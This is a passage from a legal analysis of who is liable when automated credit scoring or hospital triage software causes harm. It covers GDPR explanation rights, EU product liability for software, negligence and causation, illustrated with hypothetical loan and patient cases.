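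A court order to explain may be worth more to a claimant than damages for the delay. LG Bayreuth ordered SCHUFA to list the data behind each score that had contributed to a refusal, and to state what the score would have been without each item. Where several similar items made no difference individually, SCHUFA had to group them and give the score without the whole group. The court reasoned that a formula would be useless to the claimant but valuable to competitors, whereas these figures would show her what to change. Such figures would also give someone in Ana's position the evidence she needs to prove causation. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court ordered a credit agency to supply a proper explanation within four weeks.

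Other German courts have been less willing to order explanations. LG Bamberg refused, relying on a 2014 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice that the scoring formula is a trade secret, although the CJEU had decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* a month earlier. LG Würzburg applied its strict burden of proof to requests for information as well as to damages. The claimant then has to prove that the score decided her application before she can get the explanation that might prove it.

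*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) reports that courts across the EU disagree about whether the right to meaningful information exists only for decisions within Article 22. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a SCHUFA case on this point in June 2026. According to ad-hocnews (2026), the judges signalled that a comprehensive right to information requires an automated decision and that calculating a score does not necessarily count as one. They scheduled their ruling for 21 October. If the ruling follows that view, German claimants will need other evidence of how a bank reached its decision, such as a refusal letter that mentions the score.

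### Claims that the explanation was wrong

A company can accurately explain a bad decision. If the scoring company tells Ana that a default lowered her score, its explanation is true even though the default belongs to someone else. The company has fulfilled its duty to explain, and her claim is about the inaccurate record.

A false explanation is a separate breach, because the CJEU requires the controller to describe the procedure it actually applied. Suppose the bank tells Ana that her income was too low, when her score was the only reason. She takes on extra work, applies again three months later and is refused again. If a true explanation would have led her to discover the false default straight away, the false one cost her 300 euros in extra payments over those three months. She might also claim for distress, although the German awards described above did not involve a false explanation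 of this kind.

A rejected applicant has to find out that the bank's explanation is false before she can sue over it. This is easier when a separate company did the scoring, because she can ask both companies. If the bank says it rejected her because of her income, but the scoring company's records show that it sent the bank a very poor score that day, she has good reason to doubt the bank. If the bank does all its own scoring, she has no second account to compare and would have to rely on a complaint to the data protection authority.

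### Fines

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over automated decisions about its drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber had broken Article 22 and had not properly informed drivers under Article 13. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, adds that the decisions involved no human intervention.

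Uber has stopped the practice but has appealed, and there is no final ruling. An Uber spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said that the company's policies include human reviews (Sterling, Reuters, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The same group's complaint had already led to Dutch fines of 10 million euros in 2023 and 290 million euros in 2024 over other breaches, so the total now exceeds 1.1 billion euros. The fines do not compensate the drivers, so a driver who wants his lost earnings back has to bring his own claim and prove how much he would have earned. Uber may also use the argument that succeeded in Bayreuth, that a lawful procedure would have led to the same result, if it can show that a human reviewer would have suspended him too.

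Authorities calculate fines differently from compensation. They consider how serious the breach was, and for breaches of this kind the maximum is 4 per cent of a large company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about 44.5 billion euros, so its fine of 825 million euros amounts to roughly 1.85 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Companies do not always pay the full amount announced. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found that courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40 per cent of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced so far.

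An authority can also fine a company for a poor explanation even when no individual has proved any damage. In March 2022, the Swedish authority fined Klarna Bank over its information about automated credit decisions. Mike explains that Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data it used, such as contact and financial details, but did not tell customers which circumstances would always lead to a refusal. A company that explains its decisions badly to thousands of people probably faces a larger risk from fines than from lawsuits, because few of those people will have lost enough money to sue.

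### What Ana could claim

Ana's best claim is against the scoring company, which is the controller for both the false record and the score. The amount she can recover depends on which breach she relies on.

If she argues only that the scoring was an unlawful automated decision, the company can answer, as SCHUFA could in Bayreuth, that an employee reviewing her file would have seen the same default and might have produced the same score. She would then get no compensation for the expensive loan, but perhaps 1,000 euros for loss of control if her court followed LG Bamberg.

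If she relies on the inaccurate record, the court must consider what would have happened without the default. The scoring company's explanation shows that her score would have been high enough, and the bank's explanation shows that the score was the reason for the refusal. If she can also show that she would have taken the cheaper loan, she has a good claim for the full 3,000 euros. This claim does not depend on Article 22, so she can bring it even if a loan officer made the final decision, although she would then need to prove that a correct score would have changed the officer's decision.

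The scoring company's main defence would be that it took every reasonable step to keep the record accurate. It might show, for example, that a phone company had reported the default under Ana's name. Ana could then sue the phone company, because it is also a controller. In *Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2025), a case about an unlawful negative report to SCHUFA, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned a ruling that had denied the affected person damages, and sent the claim back for a new decision.

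The bank is less likely to be liable at first. Its automated refusal may have been lawful under the contract exception if it offered a human review, and it can argue that it had no reason to doubt the score. That argument weakens once Ana shows the bank that the default is not hers. If she does so after six months and the bank ignores her, 24 of the 30 extra payments remain. The bank could then be liable for up to 2,400 euros if a proper review would have got her the cheaper loan. If the bank and the scoring company are both responsible for the same loss, she can collect it from either of them, but only once.

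Legal costs could still use up much of the money. German courts divide costs largely according to how much of the claim succeeds. The Bamberg claimant had to pay 63 per cent of the costs and the Bayreuth claimant 75 per cent, because both had asked for far more than they won. Ana would do better to claim only the 3,000 euros she can document than to add a speculative sum for distress.

She has no claim under Article 82 against the developer of the bank's software if the developer only supplied the program, even if a flaw in it contributed to the refusal, because the developer is then neither a controller nor a processor of her data. The bank may be able to recover from the developer some of what it pays her, but only if their contract allows it. If the developer ran the software for the bank, it would be a processor and could be liable to her for breaking its own duties, for instance by ignoring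 the bank's instruction to delete the false score.

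## Product liability: when the developer pays without proof of fault

The GDPR gives Ana no claim against a developer that only supplied a program, but product liability law applies to such developers directly. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. The directive replaces one from 1985 and expressly covers software.

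The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive covers only products released before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product released on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the wording in May.

Older products stay under the 1985 directive. That could be a problem for the patient in Case B if the hospital bought its triage software years ago, because lawyers disputed whether the old rules covered software, as Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Old software can come under the new rules if an update or the system's own continuous learning substantially modifies it, because under Recital 40 the modified version counts as reaching the market on the date of the change. To keep Case B simple, suppose the triage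 software was first sold in 2027.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

Recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, whether the software runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud. Several companies can be manufacturers of the same product. If the triage software contains a defective component from another firm, such as a model that estimates the risk of heart failure, the patient can sue both that firm and the company that built it into the software.

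If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from the importer or from the developer's authorised representative in the EU. If the patient cannot identify any such company, the patient can ask a distributor of the software to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month of being asked becomes liable.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers developed and supplied it outside commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. If a triage company builds a volunteer project's model into its product, the company is therefore the only one liable for defects in the model.

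A deployer is not normally a manufacturer. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who uses ChatGPT to draft letters to clients. The adviser may be liable for mistakes in the letters under the ordinary rules, but using the software does not make her its manufacturer.

A hospital can also be a manufacturer, because Article 4 of the European Union directive defines the term to include anyone who puts their own name on a product or develops one for their own use. A public hospital that wrote its own triage software would struggle to argue that this was not commercial activity, because Recital 26 counts products made for a publicly funded service as commercial.

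The hospital is also treated as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the software outside the developer's control and then puts it into service. Retraining a system designed for adults so that it also ranks children would probably count as a substantial modification, because it changes the product's purpose and creates a new risk. Adjusting a setting that the developer intended users to change probably would not. A hospital treated as a manufacturer is strictly liable unless it proves that the defect was in a part of the software its changes did not affect.

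### What makes software defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court considers what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the particular patient or hospital expected. It considers only safety, so triage software is not defective merely because it is slow and irritating to use.

The court must take all the circumstances into account, including the product's design, its instructions, the ways people can be expected to use it and any ability it has to keep learning after the sale. According to Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, so the developer cannot avoid liability by showing that nobody programmed the mistake. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, the court must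 also consider any failure to do so. The patient could argue that triage software belongs in this category, since hospitals use it to prevent injuries from delay.

A single wrong ranking does not prove a defect. Suppose the software ranks 2 in every 100 urgent patients too low, while experienced nurses without it do so for 3 in every 100. The developer would argue that nobody is entitled to expect better. The patient might answer that the software is seriously weak for some groups, for example because it ranks 10 in every 100 urgent patients over the age of 80 too low. The directive sets no acceptable error rate and does not say whether courts should compare software with people or with other software. It does provide that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

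The developer can also raise several defences, which it must prove. One is that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This gives most software companies little protection, because it does not cover defects in software or updates within their control, and a company keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The developer has a much better defence if it supplied a safety update that the hospital failed to install.

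Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The court must judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the developer knew. If an ordinary test on hospital records would have revealed the weakness with patients over 80, the defence fails even if the developer never ran it. Countries can keep existing laws that exclude this defence. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will generally allow it.

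### When the hospital also made a mistake

If a defect and a mistake by the hospital together caused the injury, the developer still owes the patient the full amount, because Article 13(1) does not let a court reduce the developer's liability for a third party's contribution. Suppose the hospital's poor configuration accounts for a quarter of the 40,000 euros. The patient can collect all 40,000 from the developer, which can then try to recover 10,000 from the hospital under national law. If the hospital cannot pay, the developer bears that 10,000. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce the award, under Article 13(2).

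If two manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the patient can likewise recover full compensation from either. A company that builds a small firm's software into its own product may agree by contract not to seek a share of that compensation from the firm, but this does not affect the patient's claim.

All this depends on the software being defective. If a nurse typed in a heart rate of 70 instead of 170, and the software ranked the patient as it should rank someone with a heart rate of 70, the developer has a strong argument that the software wasn't defective. But manufacturers must allow for foreseeable mistakes, and Recital 31 gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. Software that treats a blank field as a normal reading could be defective even though the nurse should have filled the field in.

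Article 15 bars any contractual term or national law from limiting or excluding the developer's liability to the patient. A cap on damages in the developer's contract with the hospital affects only how the two share the cost. A waiting-room notice stating that patients accept the risk of a wrong ranking would not protect the developer either.

### Which losses the directive covers

Whether a claim is possible usually depends on the kind of loss, because Article 6 allows compensation only for death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The directive excludes property that the owner uses only for professional purposes and data used even partly for professional purposes. According to Recital 24, pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves lead to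 liability.

Ana therefore recovers none of her 3,000 euros under this directive, even if she can prove the bank's software was badly designed. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. ActuIA notes that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses their AI agent causes.

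Ana could try to fit her claim into one of the permitted categories. If the refusal made her ill, Recital 21 would require medically certified damage that affects her general state of health and could need treatment. Feeling like an outcast, as the successful claimant in Bayreuth did, would not be enough. Even if she were diagnosed with depression, she could claim only the losses it caused, such as the cost of therapy, and not the extra 3,000 euros, which resulted from the refusal. She would also have to persuade the court that credit software is unsafe if it can make a rejected applicant ill.

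She is unlikely to succeed by arguing instead that the false default is corrupted data, because the record belongs to a business that uses it professionally. Recital 20 also distinguishes data corruption from breaches of data protection law.

A French court would have difficulty compensating a damaged credit reputation under the new directive, which contains a closed list of damage and forbids more generous national rules. In *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, Michot and Kristensen (2026) report that France's highest civil court accepted in 2023 that product liability could cover non-material loss from damage to reputation, but that ruling concerned the 1985 directive.

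The directive does not affect Ana's claims under the GDPR. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI but withdrew them in 2025, as Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

The patient is in a much better position. Suppose the 40,000 euros consist of 12,000 for treatment, 18,000 in lost earnings and 10,000 for pain and suffering. The directive entitles the patient to the first two sums, 30,000 euros in all, if a defect in the software caused the injury. National law determines whether the patient can recover the remaining 10,000.

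Most decisions that people ask companies to explain resemble Ana's. A rejected loan or job application rarely injures anyone physically, and this directive would not make the developer of a recruitment system liable solely because the system discriminates against women. Strict liability and the right to an explanation overlap mainly in areas such as health care, where a wrong decision can injure someone.

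### Getting evidence from the developer

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which requires evidence about software that someone else owns. Article 9 lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.

| | Explanation under the GDPR | Disclosure under the directive |
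|---|---|---|
| Who must provide it | The controller, such as a bank or scoring company | The defendant, usually the developer |
| When | Normally within a month of a request | During a lawsuit, if the court orders it |
| What the person must show first | That software alone made a significant decision about them | That the claim for compensation is plausible |
| What the person receives | An account of how the software used their data | Relevant evidence, such as test results or error reports |
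| What happens if the company refuses | A possible fine, and compensation for any damage caused | The court presumes that the product was defective |

Under Article 9, the developer may have to hand over existing files and also, according to Recital 42, create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. For example, a patient who couldn't interpret a million lines of test data might get a table of error rates by age group.

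Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, so the patient cannot demand everything in the hope of finding something useful. The court can protect trade secrets by redacting documents or by limiting who may see them or attend a hearing.

The practical value of Article 9 will depend on national courts. Michot and Kristensen point out that the directive defines neither "evidence" nor what counts as failing to disclose it. Courts will have to decide, for example, whether a developer that supplies its test results three months late has failed to comply. Reed Smith reports that some countries are writing new disclosure rules for these cases while others are relying wholly or partly on existing procedure. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the directive requires more than current Belgian law on producing documents.

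The developer can use the same procedure against the patient. If the developer shows that it needs evidence to defend itself, the court must order the patient to disclose relevant material. That could include medical records from before the injury, which might show that the patient would have suffered some of the harm even without the delay. It could also include an explanation the hospital gave the patient.

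Article 9 covers only the parties to the lawsuit. A hospital that simply used the software is not a defendant under this directive, so a patient who sues only the developer cannot use Article 9 to get the hospital's records. National law may offer another way to get them. The GDPR and, later, Article 86 of the AI Act also oblige the hospital to provide some of this information without a lawsuit.

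### When the court presumes a defect

Article 10 eases the burden of proof through presumptions that the developer can rebut. Courts presume a defect if the developer refuses to disclose evidence or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Triage software that put every unconscious patient at the end of the queue would be a clear example of such a malfunction.

A court must also presume that the product was defective if the patient shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred. This includes products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation (Recital 46). Michot and Kristensen say that breaches of the AI Act's safety requirements will trigger the presumption. The developer's duty to supply instructions that let a hospital interpret the output could well be such a requirement, because someone can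 be injured if the hospital misunderstands a ranking. The duty to explain a decision to the affected person is less likely to qualify, since it falls on the deployer and mainly helps people understand and challenge decisions. However, the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet.

Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the defect typically causes that kind of damage. A delayed diagnosis followed by a worse injury might qualify, although a developer could fairly argue that many emergency patients get worse however quickly a doctor sees them.

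The broadest presumption applies when the claimant would face excessive difficulties proving the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure. The claimant must then show only that the defect or the link is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty and says the claimant need not explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. Reed Smith reports that proposed laws in Finland and Sweden describe the required difficulty in less demanding terms, which may conflict with the directive.

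### How an explanation can help either side

An explanation obtained before the lawsuit can help the patient show that the claim is plausible. Suppose the hospital confirms that staff entered every measurement correctly and that the software lowered the patient's priority mainly because of a normal temperature. The patient takes this to an independent doctor, who states that the other symptoms called for immediate treatment. The two documents together make a defect plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose how often the software made similar errors, and it presumes the defect if the developer refuses.

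The explanation might add little in some cases. If a medical report shows that a patient with obvious signs of a heart attack waited four hours behind people with sprained ankles, the report alone could make the claim plausible. The patient would then have obtained the same disclosure without a right to an explanation, and the right would not have shifted any liability. The explanation is most useful when the medical records do not show whether the staff or the software made the mistake.

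The explanation can also help the developer. If it shows that the nurse typed 70 instead of 170, and that the correct figure would have put the patient first, the developer can use it to rebut a presumption that the software was defective. The patient would then have to bring a negligence claim against the hospital.

An explanation might deprive the patient of the broadest presumption. The clearer the account of what happened, the easier it is for the developer to argue that proving the case is no longer excessively difficult. Losing the presumption should matter little if the explanation also identifies the defect, but it would be unfair to a patient who learns which measurements lowered the ranking and still cannot tell whether a safe system would have treated them that way. Courts should distinguish between these cases, because a patient cannot judge the model's design from an account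 of one ranking.

### Whether explaining a system protects its maker

Some drugs slow the heart, so a patient taking one can be seriously ill and still have a normal heart rate. Suppose the developer's manual warns that the software often ranks such patients too low. The hospital buys the software anyway, and after the injury it explains the patient's ranking fully and accurately. The developer might argue that it has been open about its system and that responsibility now lies with the hospital that chose to use it.

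Most of this argument fails under Recital 31. A warning or other information cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". This fits Article 7, which measures safety by what the public may expect. The patient never saw the manual and could not have acted on it.

Information still has some effect because Article 7 requires courts to consider a product's instructions and presentation. If the manual restricts the software to adults, a court would be less likely to find it defective merely because it ranks children badly, unless the developer could foresee that hospitals would use it for children anyway. The warning about heart drugs, by contrast, describes a danger in the product's normal use, because emergency departments cannot turn away everyone who takes a common medicine.

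The difficult cases are in between. The manual might tell nurses to check these patients by hand, and the software might flag them automatically. If the check is quick and reliable, the system as a whole may be as safe as the public can expect. The developer would then have a reasonable defence, but only if the precaution works in a busy hospital, because the warning alone would not be enough.

An explanation given to the patient afterwards could not have made the software safer while the patient was waiting. An explanation shown to the nurse at the time might have revealed the mistake, but it could also have made matters worse. If the screen gave "normal blood pressure" as the reason for a low ranking when the model had relied on something else, the nurse might have left a dangerous ranking in place. The better view is that a misleading message can be part of the defect because the software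 generated it while running, though the developer could point out that Recital 13 excludes mere information from the definition of a product.

Disclosing a weakness can also undermine the developer's defence. A manual that describes the problem with heart drugs is good evidence that the developer could have discovered it, so the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge would almost certainly fail. This gives companies some reason to write vague manuals, but the incentive is limited because the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, and a vague manual may itself count against the product's safety.

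### Which countries have adopted the rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into line with the directive. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith. Twelve countries had draft legislation and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. In Austria, consultation on the draft law ended on 12 November, and by 4 December the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

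These delays could affect claimants, because a directive generally does not bind private companies until a national law implements it. If the patient's country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. A developer might still be able to argue that its software is not a product.

Great Britain does not have to adopt the directive. Michot and Kristensen reported in May 2026 that the United Kingdom had not changed its product liability rules, but that the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, was consulting on proposals covering similar issues. Northern Ireland must implement the directive by the same deadline as the EU countries, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*.

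## Negligence: what an explanation proves, and against whom

Strict liability for defective products does not normally apply to a hospital that only uses triage software, because the hospital is not the manufacturer. The patient in Case B can still sue the hospital in negligence, and the developer too. For either claim, the patient must prove a duty of care, a breach, causation and damage.

An explanation may help prove one of these elements but not another. ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decisions, describes work by Snoswell, Fraser and Simcock on how the opacity of AI hinders tort claims. They argue that an explanation for a lawsuit has to address the elements of the particular claim. For example, a list of factors may show why the software ranked the patient low without showing that anyone was careless.

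Courts have decided few cases of this kind. Fraser and Stardust interviewed 20 people who work on public interest litigation and technology law in Australia for *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* (2025). They found that lawsuits there had so far clarified little about automated decisions. The best-known lawsuit concerned Robodebt, a system that wrongly demanded money back from welfare recipients. The government settled and agreed to repay more than 751 million Australian dollars, so the case created no binding law.

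### Duty of care

A hospital owes its patients a duty of care. A court would probably find that a company selling triage software owes them one too, because the company can foresee that a wrong ranking may injure someone. However, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. If a hospital used an ordinary chatbot for triage without telling its developer, the developer could rely on that conclusion.

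An explanation adds little at this stage, because the duty depends on the relationship between the parties before anything went wrong.

Ana would face a serious obstacle if she sued in England, because her loss is purely economic. The claimant also lost the leading case on a false credit record, *Smeaton v Equifax* (2013). A court had made a bankruptcy order against Smeaton in 2001 and later rescinded it. Hunton's *UK Court of Appeal Overturns Damages Award for Inaccurate Credit Reference Records* explains that Equifax, a credit reference agency, had no automatic way to find out about such changes. It kept the bankruptcy on his file until 2006, and he said this had prevented him from getting credit for a business venture.

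The trial judge found Equifax liable, but the Court of Appeal reversed. It held unanimously that a credit reference agency owes members of the public no duty of care in negligence, according to Fountain Court, whose barristers represented Equifax. Kelsall, a lawyer who welcomed the judgment, gives the court's three reasons: the loss was not foreseeable, the relationship was not close enough, and a duty would not be fair, just and reasonable. The Data Protection Act then in force required accurate records, but the court refused to add a matching common-law duty (Pinsent Masons' *Credit reference agencies not obliged to ensure 'absolute' data accuracy*). Even the statutory duty was not absolute. Panopticon's *Court of Appeal gives judgment on credit reference agencies* (2013) quotes Lord Justice Davis as saying that it raised questions of reasonableness.

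The point about foreseeability looks weak in a case like Ana's. If a scoring company knows that banks refuse nearly everyone with a poor score, it can easily foresee the harm a false default will cause, and an explanation naming the score as the reason would be direct evidence of this. In a comparable case in 1994, the House of Lords held that an employer could owe a duty of care to a former employee about whom it wrote a careless reference. But an employer has dealt with the employee directly, whereas a scoring company may never have had contact with Ana.

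The argument from fairness is stronger, because data protection law already lets her claim financial loss from the scoring company, so she loses little if a court refuses her a second claim against it. The refusal matters more if the developer of the bank's software was at fault. Neither the GDPR nor strict product liability gives her a claim against a developer that only supplied the program, so negligence would have been her main basis for a claim.

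Other countries treat pure economic loss differently. Germany's general tort provision protects the body, health, property and similar rights but not purely financial interests, while French law has no general bar on claims for pure economic loss.

### Breach and the cost of checking

Suppose the bank could have somebody check every file before it refuses a loan. The check costs 2 euros a file and catches every error. One file in 500 contains an error that costs the applicant 3,000 euros, so the expected loss is 6 euros a file. A bank that skips the check looks careless, because the check costs a third of the loss it would prevent.

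The check costs more than it saves if fewer than one file in 1,500 contains such an error, or if it catches fewer than a third of the errors at the original error rate.

The American judge Learned Hand stated this test in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. He reasoned that someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. American courts and scholars still use the idea, but judges usually tell juries to consider what a reasonable person would have done rather than give them the formula. English courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the cost of preventing it, but don't treat the calculation as decisive. The Principles of European Tort Law list the cost of precautions as one factor among several. Courts judge doctors and other professionals mainly by what competent colleagues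 would have done.

The test does not apply to compensation claims under the GDPR or to strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for a defect no matter how much it would have cost to prevent.

Similar reasoning helped the defendant in *Smeaton*. The trial judge thought Equifax should have arranged a system for learning about rescinded orders. Lord Justice Tomlinson considered this unrealistic because the evidence suggested it would benefit only a tiny number of people. If one file in 50,000 had such an error, for example, checking a file would prevent an average loss of 6 cents.

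An explanation can change the answer by making the check cheaper. If the bank receives only a score, an analyst would need an hour, costing 40 euros, to find out what lay behind it, and a court is unlikely to require that for an expected loss of 6 euros. But suppose the scoring company also sends its main reason, an unpaid phone bill, with the debtor's name and date of birth. A clerk can compare these with the application for 2 euros, which is less than the expected loss, so the bank no longer has a good excuse for not checking.

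Liability can therefore extend to anyone who receives the explanation and can act on it. The scoring company remains liable because it made the original mistake, so Ana may have a second careless party to blame. She may also now be able to check for mistakes herself, which raises the separate question of contributory fault.

The same reasoning applies when a hospital chooses its software. If two systems are equally accurate and only one shows its reasons, the hospital will struggle to justify buying the other. The choice is harder if the opaque system is more accurate. Suppose it ranks 20 urgent patients in every 1,000 too low, while the explainable system ranks 26 too low. If the displayed reasons let nurses catch 10 of those 26 mistakes, 16 remain and the explainable system is safer. If nurses catch three, 23 remain and the hospital should prefer the opaque system. A court would need evidence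 of how well nurses perform with each system, which a developer's accuracy figures alone do not provide.

Legal IT Insider reports that the Taskforce thought a professional could also be negligent for failing to use software that a competent member of the profession would have used. But Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) argues that disregarding an AI system is not unreasonable merely because the system gets better test results, since the professional may not know enough about it. Greater transparency would weaken that excuse, so explanations can expose a doctor to criticism for rejecting good advice as well as for accepting bad advice.

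### What explainable systems could mean for doctors and manufacturers

*Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this might work in health care. It compares two imaginary systems, an "Oracle" that gives a diagnosis without reasons and an "AI Colleague" that justifies its diagnosis as precisely as a doctor would. The comparison is a theoretical model and uses no data on real doctors or court cases.

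Under the model's assumptions, the doctor owes nothing if she accepts a correct diagnosis from either system or rejects a wrong one, and bears the whole loss if she rejects a correct one. Her liability depends on the system only when she accepts a wrong diagnosis. With the Oracle, she shares the loss with the manufacturer or escapes it altogether, since she had no good way to spot the mistake. With the AI Colleague, she bears all of it, because she should have spotted the mistake from the reasons the system gave.

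The 40,000-euro injury from Case B shows the effect if a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from the Oracle pays half, and the Oracle is right only 40 per cent of the time. If she always agrees, she can expect to pay 60 per cent of 20,000 euros, or 12,000. If she always disagrees, she can expect to pay 40 per cent of the full 40,000, or 16,000. She can therefore expect to pay less by following a system that is usually wrong. Nobody should certify such a system, but the incentive to agree grows with accuracy. Wei and colleagues call this a form of defensive medicine, in which doctors avoid lawsuits by making choices that are worse for their patients.

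For the AI Colleague, they calculated how diligent a doctor must be before she does better by assessing each diagnosis herself than by always agreeing with the system. They measured diligence as a percentage of a perfectly diligent doctor's. By their formula, if the system is right 70 per cent of the time and its explanations are half as good as they could be, the threshold is about 81 per cent. With perfect explanations it falls to 50 per cent, so many more doctors do better by making their own assessments.

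These thresholds depend on formulas that Wei and colleagues assumed. One assumption is that doctors spot mistakes more easily in a more accurate system, but doctors who rarely see a mistake might stop looking for them. In the model, when the system is 70 per cent accurate, even a perfectly diligent doctor with perfect explanations misses 30 per cent of the errors and has to pay for them. A court would normally excuse a doctor who missed something that any competent colleague would also have missed, so the model probably overstates what explainable systems would cost careful doctors.

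Wei and colleagues conclude that the manufacturer of an explainable system has only limited liability, mainly for explanations that do not match how the system reached its diagnosis. If such a mismatch misled a diligent doctor, the manufacturer could be solely liable. They also argue that once a system is accurate enough for certification, its manufacturer should care more about explainability than further accuracy, because explanations transfer control and responsibility to the doctor.

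Of the arguments that explanations relieve developers of liability, this one has the clearest mechanism, but it applies only when a doctor or nurse sees the explanation in time to act. A nurse cannot be responsible for ignoring an explanation that was sent to the patient a month later. EU law also limits how far liability shifts to clinicians, because a doctor's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer of defective software owes the patient under strict product liability.

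The transfer may still happen in practice, because patients tend to sue whoever is easiest to sue. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases across 25 EU countries from 2000 to 2016, which they attribute partly to the cost of litigation. They add that a manufacturer might argue that software that misses a lesion performs poorly but isn't defective. A patient with an explanation showing that the doctor overlooked an obvious mistake may prefer to sue the doctor and avoid that argument.

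How the hospital organises the work can matter as much as the explanation. Research in radiology suggests that doctors judge most independently when the software gives its opinion after they have formed their own, and less so when it reads the images first or filters out those it classifies as normal. A hospital that runs the software first and gives staff ten seconds to review each result would struggle to blame a nurse for agreeing with it.

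### Causation

An explanation is usually most useful for proving causation. A counterfactual explanation, such as a statement that the bank would have accepted Ana without the default, directly addresses the but-for test.

She now has another way to get that evidence. Under the EU's new consumer credit directive, a lender that uses automated processing to assess someone's creditworthiness must explain the assessment if the applicant asks. The rules have applied since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Because they require only that automated processing was involved, they should also help applicants when a loan officer made the final decision.

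If Ana's income was also below the bank's minimum, removing the default would not have got her the loan, and the explanation would defeat her claim. A true explanation can also mislead. Suppose a phone company and a shop each wrongly reported a default, and either entry was enough for a refusal. Removing only one entry would not change the decision, so two accurate counterfactual statements would suggest that neither company caused her loss. The Principles of European Tort Law avoid this result by treating each company's report as a cause. Ana's lawyer would need to ask what the score would have been without either entry.

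In Case B, the explanation may show that the software failed to account for a symptom, but it cannot show that faster treatment would have prevented the injury. The patient needs medical evidence for that, and it may be uncertain. Suppose prompt treatment would have had a 40 per cent chance of preventing the injury. An English court would normally award nothing, because prevention was less likely than not. France and Italy compensate a lost chance of recovery, as Wei and colleagues note, so a court there might award 40 per cent of 40,000 euros, or 16,000 euros. German law presumes causation if the practitioner was grossly negligent in a way likely to cause such an injury. An explanation could help the patient prove such negligence, for instance by showing that the nurse ignored a plainly absurd reason displayed on the screen.

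The developer might argue that the nurse's failure to intervene broke the chain of causation. This argument will rarely succeed if the developer could foresee that busy nurses would follow the ranking. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the Taskforce's view that a developer or deployer could be liable for what an AI does autonomously unless the harm was unforeseeable.

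### Whether a post-hoc explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Many explanations of complex models are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method estimates how much each input contributed to the output without fully describing how the model works. Suppose such a method starts from an average score of 640 and reports that the default took 150 points off Ana's score, her income added 20 and her long residence at one address added 10, giving her actual score of 520. The figures would be the same if the default were someone else's, because the method describes only what the model did with the data, not whether the data was true.

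SmarterArticles describes three groups of 2026 publications that criticise such explanations. A team in Germany showed that the most popular methods cannot establish whether a decision was wrong, for mathematical reasons. The Polish legal scholar Łukasz Górski called technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". A systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the literature meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so.

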